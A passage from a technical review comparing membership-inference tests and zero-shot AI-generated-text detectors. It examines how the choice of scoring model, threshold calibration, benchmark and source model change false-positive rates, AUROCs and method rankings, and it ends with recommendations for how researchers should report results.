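This makes the evidence against reference models hard to trust. Zare Zade and colleagues used small models from the target's own family as references, such as a 70-million-parameter Pythia, and found them worse than plain surprisal on most benchmarks. For a 12-billion-parameter Pythia on MIMIR, the AUROC was 0.64 with the reference and 0.82 without. Plain surprisal scores far below 0.82 on unfiltered text, so they probably used a strictly filtered version, which puts references at a disadvantage. On Chinese patents split by date, the AUROC for Qwen1.5-72B was 0.55 with plain surprisal and 0.34 with a reference. The large model's advantage over the small one was usually greater on patents it could not have trained on, which memorization can't explain.

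Thresholds set on such benchmarks are also unreliable. Duan and colleagues set the reference test's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the recent Wikipedia articles, but at that threshold the test flagged 23% of non-members from the original period.

Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from Pythia's checkpoints. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and published its order, so the texts from before and after any checkpoint come from the same distribution. For the checkpoint at step 97,000, earlier texts are members and later ones are non-members. Word-counting classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.5, as expected, and so did all six membership tests, including plain surprisal, compression, Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++. Across targets from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no AUROC was above 0.513, and larger targets were no easier to test.

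They didn't test any method with reference models, because training enough of them would have cost too much. The comparison of public references for Pythia therefore still relies on Duan and colleagues' data, where even the ordinary non-members went through a mild filter. The results from Mattern, Hayes, Ilić and their colleagues don't have this problem, since all three groups chose the target's training texts at random.

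An auditor outside the lab can't randomly assign texts as members or non-members. To set a false positive rate, the auditor needs non-members of the same kind and period as the suspected text. Hayes and colleagues describe getting them in practice as an unsolved problem, because it depends on cooperation from model developers and data owners.

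## Does a result obtained with one scoring model hold with another?

An operator who changes the scoring model should always set a new threshold. The change may also affect how well the detector separates human from machine text, and it can even change which of two detection methods works better. But different texts can have all of these effects even with the same scorer, so a change of scorer isn't always the reason a published result fails to hold.

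### Thresholds, separation and rankings

A threshold set with one scoring model can fail with another, even if both models separate human and AI text equally well. Suppose a new model assigns every text an average loss 0.5 nats per token lower than the old one did. The texts stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a detector that flags text averaging below 2.5 nats per token will now flag everything that used to average below 3.0, which may include a lot of human writing.

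Two methods can keep the same ranking with a new scoring model even when both perform worse. If the new model lowers one method's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.85 and the other's from 0.90 to 0.80, the first method is still better. The order reverses only if the first method's AUROC falls by over 0.05 more than the second's.

### Thresholds drift even when the scorer stays the same

Tests by Tang and colleagues show how much a threshold's false-positive rate can change even when the scoring model stays the same. For each detector, they chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of 2,000 human texts from GEN's development data. They then applied it to new human texts from GEN and two other benchmarks. The table gives the share of human texts wrongly flagged.

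| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.9% | 24.9% | 3.7% |
| Binoculars | 3.8% | 30.2% | 6.6% |
| CPD | 3.8% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Binoculars wrongly flagged about 1,800 of the 6,000 human texts in DetectRL-X. If an operator had changed the scorer at the same time, the new scorer would have looked like the obvious culprit. Resetting the threshold would bring the false positives back to 5%, but Binoculars would then catch only 9% of the machine texts instead of 57%. (The published Binoculars threshold of 0.901 is stricter than the 0.923 used here, so it would have flagged fewer texts of both kinds.)

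Plain likelihood's false positive rate stayed close to its target on all three benchmarks, but the method caught only 7% of the machine-generated texts in DetectRL-X, too few to be useful.

CPD drifted less than Binoculars, partly because it adjusts for text length. When Tang and colleagues simply averaged CPD's centred gains over the tokens, its false positive rate on DetectRL-X rose from 7.0% to 11.9%. Averages vary more in short texts, so a fixed threshold can flag more of them. Text length probably doesn't explain Fast-DetectGPT's drift, because its formula already adjusts for length in much the same way as CPD's.

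Changing the scorer can move the scores just as far. Replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version raised CPD's average score for human texts from 0.06 to 1.49. If human scores are normally distributed and their spread didn't change, the Falcon-7B threshold of 2.06 would flag about 30% of human texts instead of 4%.

The official Binoculars software makes it easy to apply a threshold to models it wasn't set for. David (2026), in *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, notes that the software's reference thresholds are for the Falcon pair. An operator who switches to two other models and keeps those thresholds does not know what the false positive rate will be.

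Even when the average false positive rate barely changes, a new scorer can change whose writing the detector flags. Stowe and Patil (2026), in *Spotlights and Blindspots*, ran Fast-DetectGPT with three scorers on collections of purely human writing. These are the shares it wrongly flagged at its default threshold:

| Human writing | GPT-Neo | GPT-J | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 15% | 14% | 25% |
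| School essays | 15% | 21% | 17% |
| Posts on X | 17% | 21% | 4% |
| Average | 16% | 18% | 15% |

Falcon-7B had the lowest average, but it flagged far more of the short stories than the other two models did. A fiction website that chose its scoring model by the average would have picked the worst of the three for its writers.

### Separation depends on the source model too

The AUROCs of 0.03 and 0.78 that plain likelihood had on the two GPT-OSS models, with Falcon-7B as the scorer, were the extremes among the eight source models in GEN:

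| Family | Smaller model | AUROC | Larger model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.38 | 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 0.30 | 72B | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 0.03 | 120B | 0.78 |
| Llama | 3.1-8B | 0.34 | 3.3-70B | 0.53 |

The larger model's text looked more machine-like in all four families, although the two Llama models also come from different releases. The overall AUROC was 0.43, close to chance, but the detector separated one source well and another almost perfectly in the wrong order. Testing it only on GPT-OSS-120B would not reveal how it performs on GPT-OSS-20B.

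Changing the scorer had a smaller effect on the overall result. Across five scorers, the AUROC of plain likelihood on all of GEN ranged from 0.37 to 0.54. This range understates the scorer's importance, because an average over eight sources varies less than the result for any one source. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the best and worst mismatched scorers for a single source differed by as much as 0.39.

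Stowe and Patil's results also suggest that the texts can matter more than the scorer. Across seven test sets, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.77 with both GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and 0.80 with Falcon-7B. With each scorer, the AUROC was about 1.00 on the easiest set and below 0.60 on the hardest. Some of the hard sets contain text paraphrased or altered to make detection difficult.

Membership tests have a similar problem, since the best public reference model for Pythia was no better than chance for OLMo-7B.

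### A new scorer can reverse the ranking of methods

*SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) reports the clearest reversal, from a test of six zero-shot detectors with three scorers. Two of the detectors are new to this report. NTS compares a text's likelihood at a low and a high temperature. DNA-GPT cuts off the end of a text, has a model write several new endings, and compares their likelihood with that of the original ending. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the EvoBench and RAID benchmarks.

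| Detector | Falcon-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.858 | 0.877 | 0.726 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.703 |
| NTS | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.630 |
| DNA-GPT | 0.766 | 0.727 | 0.761 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.736 | 0.751 | 0.801 |
| Entropy | 0.595 | 0.672 | 0.755 |

Binoculars outperformed plain likelihood by about 0.12 with Falcon-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but did worse than it by 0.075 with Qwen3-8B. Entropy, the worst method with the other two scoring models, also outperformed Binoculars with Qwen3-8B. A researcher who used only Qwen3-8B might reasonably conclude that correcting the raw likelihood makes detection worse.

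The reversal partly depends on the measure. At a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars caught more machine text than any of the other five methods with all three scorers. With Qwen3-8B, it caught 35% on average, compared with 29% for plain likelihood. But plain likelihood caught more than Binoculars on EvoBench (49% compared with 33%) and less on RAID (8% compared with 37%). The evidence for a reversal is therefore strong on EvoBench, but on RAID the reversal appears only in AUROC.

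Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B's training as a chat and reasoning model may have changed its probabilities in a way that hurts methods such as Binoculars. They didn't test this, and two results suggest it isn't the full explanation. NTS used only the base version of Qwen3-8B, which hasn't had that further training, and still did worse with it than with either of the other scorers. In Bao, Ren and colleagues' tests, Binoculars also did worse than plain likelihood with the older Qwen2.5 models, which aren't reasoning models. The cause may be something the Qwen models share, such as their pretraining data.

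Jiang and colleagues' own detector, SPADE, works best with the scorer that suits Binoculars least. It learns two soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed in front of a text in the same way as the words of a prompt. Training adjusts one so that it makes machine text more likely and the other so that it makes human text more likely. The score is

$$\mathrm{SPADE}(x) = \log p(x\mid c_{\mathrm{AI}}) - \log p(x\mid c_{\mathrm{human}})$$

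where $c_{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{human}}$ are the two prompts. This resembles the ideal likelihood ratio, with one scoring model supplying both halves. SPADE needs labelled examples to learn the prompts, so it isn't a zero-shot detector.

SPADE's average AUROC was 0.919 with Falcon-7B, 0.960 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.967 with Qwen3-8B. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B also worked better than Falcon-7B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a scorer's pretraining matters more than its size, though the scorers they compared differ in many other ways.

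SPADE's advantage over Binoculars depends heavily on the scorer. On RAID, SPADE's AUROC was 0.24 higher with Qwen3-8B, the scorer in the paper's main comparison, but only 0.004 higher with Falcon-7B. At a 5% false positive rate, Binoculars with Falcon-7B caught slightly more machine text than SPADE (67.5% against 66.9%).

SPADE's resistance to tampering didn't fully hold across scoring models either. With Qwen3-8B, it caught an average of 84% of machine-written texts across 11 kinds of alteration. With Llama-3.1-8B, one of those alterations, inserting invisible zero-width spaces, cut the share caught from 92% to 23%.

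Stowe and Patil found a smaller reversal. They ranked 15 detectors by AUROC on each test set, with Binoculars always using Falcon models. Fast-DetectGPT's average rank was 2.1 with Falcon-7B, ahead of Binoculars at 4.0, but 5.3 with GPT-J and 5.4 with GPT-Neo, behind Binoculars. When they instead ranked the detectors by the share of machine text caught at a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT was ahead of Binoculars with all three scoring models.

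### When does the ranking hold?

A method with a large enough lead can stay ahead whichever scorer is used. Tang and colleagues tested six detectors on GEN with five scorers. Here are the AUROCs for four of them, with a single model in every role:

| Scorer | CPD | NTS | Plain likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
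| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

CPD ranked first, NTS second and Fast-DetectGPT last with every scorer. The order of the three methods between NTS and Fast-DetectGPT depended on the scorer. CPD's AUROC varied by 0.14 across scorers but was always at least 0.15 higher than that of NTS.

The agreement about last place is less meaningful because several of the lowest AUROCs come from inverted signals. At a 5% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT ranked third of the six with Falcon-7B and GPT-Neo.

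Changing the scorer might overturn CPD's lead more easily on other texts. Tang and colleagues compared the five scorers only on GEN, where the other detectors did especially badly. On HART, CPD led the next-best detector by just 0.05. They also left out Binoculars, so their comparison doesn't show whether the reversal Jiang and colleagues found would happen on GEN.

The type of text can change how detectors rank, even with the same scorer. In Tang and colleagues' test on machine drafts that people had rewritten, CPD and Binoculars had almost the same AUROC, and two-model Fast-DetectGPT caught more of the drafts than CPD did at a 5% false positive rate (80% against 69%). The test had only about 100 rewritten drafts, so the gap could be partly chance. The ranking also depends on what is being detected. On HART's mixture of original and edited texts, CPD was the best of eight detectors at telling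 who wrote the first draft and the worst at telling whether the final wording came from a machine.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) give a weaker example of a stable ranking in *Luminol-AIDetect*. Their detector shuffles a text and measures how much its perplexity changes. With GPT-Neo as the scorer, shuffling typically multiplied the perplexity of machine text by four or five, but raised that of human text by only 20% to 60%. They repeated their tests with GPT-2 and report that their detector ranked the same against Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT in the share of machine texts missed.

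The order did change for false positives, with Luminol-AIDetect going from the lowest rate of the three detectors to the highest when its scorer was changed from GPT-Neo to GPT-2. On news articles in 18 languages, it wrongly flagged almost no human texts with GPT-Neo but 6.1% with GPT-2, compared with 0.2% for Binoculars and 0.9% for Fast-DetectGPT. La Cava and Tagarelli changed only their own detector's scorer, so the test doesn't show how GPT-2 would have affected the other two. They also seem to have used different settings to measure false positives and missed AI texts, which makes the ranking harder to interpret.

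Formatting may explain why their method works with such different scorers. The method shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the paragraph has only one sentence. In their news data, human articles have a single paragraph of about 19 sentences, whereas machine articles have nearly ten paragraphs of about one sentence each. The method therefore mostly shuffles sentences in the human articles and words in the machine ones. Almost any language model would assign a lower likelihood to text with shuffled words than to text with shuffled sentences, whoever wrote it.

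### Do scoring models age?

Falcon-7B dates from 2023, but many detectors still use it to score text from much newer models. David tested Binoculars on stories and scientific articles written by four OpenAI models (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) and four Anthropic models (from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Sonnet). The OpenAI texts also included news articles. He used both the Falcon pair and newer pairs, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, for scoring, and concluded that zero-shot detection fails on text from the newer source models.

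Other tests show that this conclusion is too broad. In the *kNNProxy* tests, Binoculars with the Falcon pair had an average AUROC of 0.97 across eight commercial models. On HART, whose source models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it detected 86% of the machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. David's test was stricter, allowing only 1% false positives.

Tang and colleagues report AUROCs for Binoculars of 0.91 on HART, 0.68 on DetectRL-X and 0.46 on GEN. HART's source models date from 2024 or earlier, while the other two benchmarks include models from 2025, but newer models can't explain the whole drop from HART to GEN. Those two benchmarks share two source models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, on which Binoculars averaged 0.63 in GEN. If HART's six source models contributed equally to its score, Binoculars must have averaged at least 0.73 on the same two in HART, even if it was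 perfect on the other four. At least some of the drop therefore comes from the prompts, the human texts or other features of the benchmarks.

Release dates also predict the results within GEN poorly. Binoculars had its highest AUROC, 0.86, on GPT-OSS-120B, which was released in August 2025 and was one of the two newest source models. Its AUROC was 0.29 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is about a year older. If newer models were simply harder to detect, Binoculars would have scored higher on the older model.

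A newer scorer does not reliably improve detection. Among Tang and colleagues' five scorers, Llama-3.1-8B was the newest and GPT-Neo-2.7B the oldest. Plain likelihood did best with the newest and worst with the oldest, but CPD and NTS both did better with the oldest than with the newest. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the newest of the three scorers in the table was the best for plain likelihood and SPADE but the worst for Binoculars. An operator who updates the scorer because the source models have changed should therefore check that the update improves detection with the method in use.

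Training a detector on labelled examples doesn't remove the problem. David's trained classifiers worked well on text from the models represented in their training data, but transferred unevenly between older and newer models. He recommends recalibrating detectors regularly instead of relying on a single permanent one. None of these tests includes text from a model released in 2026, so they provide little evidence of how well the detectors work on the newest chatbots.

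### What should researchers report?

Researchers should give the full name and version of each model, say whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, and state its role in the detector. "Llama 8B" isn't enough, because replacing Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B lowered one detector's AUROC by 0.09 in Bao, Ren and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues include a table showing which version each method used, so readers can tell that NTS did badly with the base version of Qwen3-8B.

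To show that one method beats another, researchers should run both with several scorers from different families and publish every result. La Cava and Tagarelli varied the scorer only for the new method, so we can't tell whether its rivals would have benefited more from the same change. Jiang and colleagues call for a more systematic comparison of this kind in their own paper.

A threshold is much easier to judge if researchers set it on one dataset and report the false positive rate on others, as Tang and colleagues did. Researchers usually report the share of machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate, using a threshold chosen with the test data, but an operator has to choose one in advance. Testing the same threshold with a second scorer on the same texts would also show how much of the change in the false positive rate comes from the scorer.

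Evaluators should fix the detector's decision rule beforehand and report results for each source model as well as the average, so that readers can see any source for which the signal is reversed.

Stowe and Patil recommend using several measures and explaining the choice of each. In their tests, Binoculars had an average rank of 2.6 out of 15 for precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and 11.0 for recall (the share of machine texts it caught). They then reset each detector's threshold to make its two error rates equal. Binoculars' scores stayed the same, but its average ranks changed to 11.7 for precision and 1.0 for recall.

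A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. Suppose 2% of human texts look more machine-like than any machine text, and the other 98% look less machine-like than all of them. The AUROC is 0.98, but at a 1% false positive rate the detector flags only the most machine-like half of those unusual human texts and catches no machine text. David found real detectors with high AUROCs that caught almost no machine text at low false positive rates.

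Measuring very low false positive rates also requires many human texts. If a detector flags none of 2,000 human texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate is 0.1%, it would take around 10,000 human texts to produce ten false positives on average. David criticises earlier work for using samples too small to support such claims, and he set aside millions of human documents to test his own trained detectors.

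Publishing each text's score, source and length would let readers do many of these checks themselves, such as applying their own threshold, leaving out a source model or comparing two scorers on the same texts.
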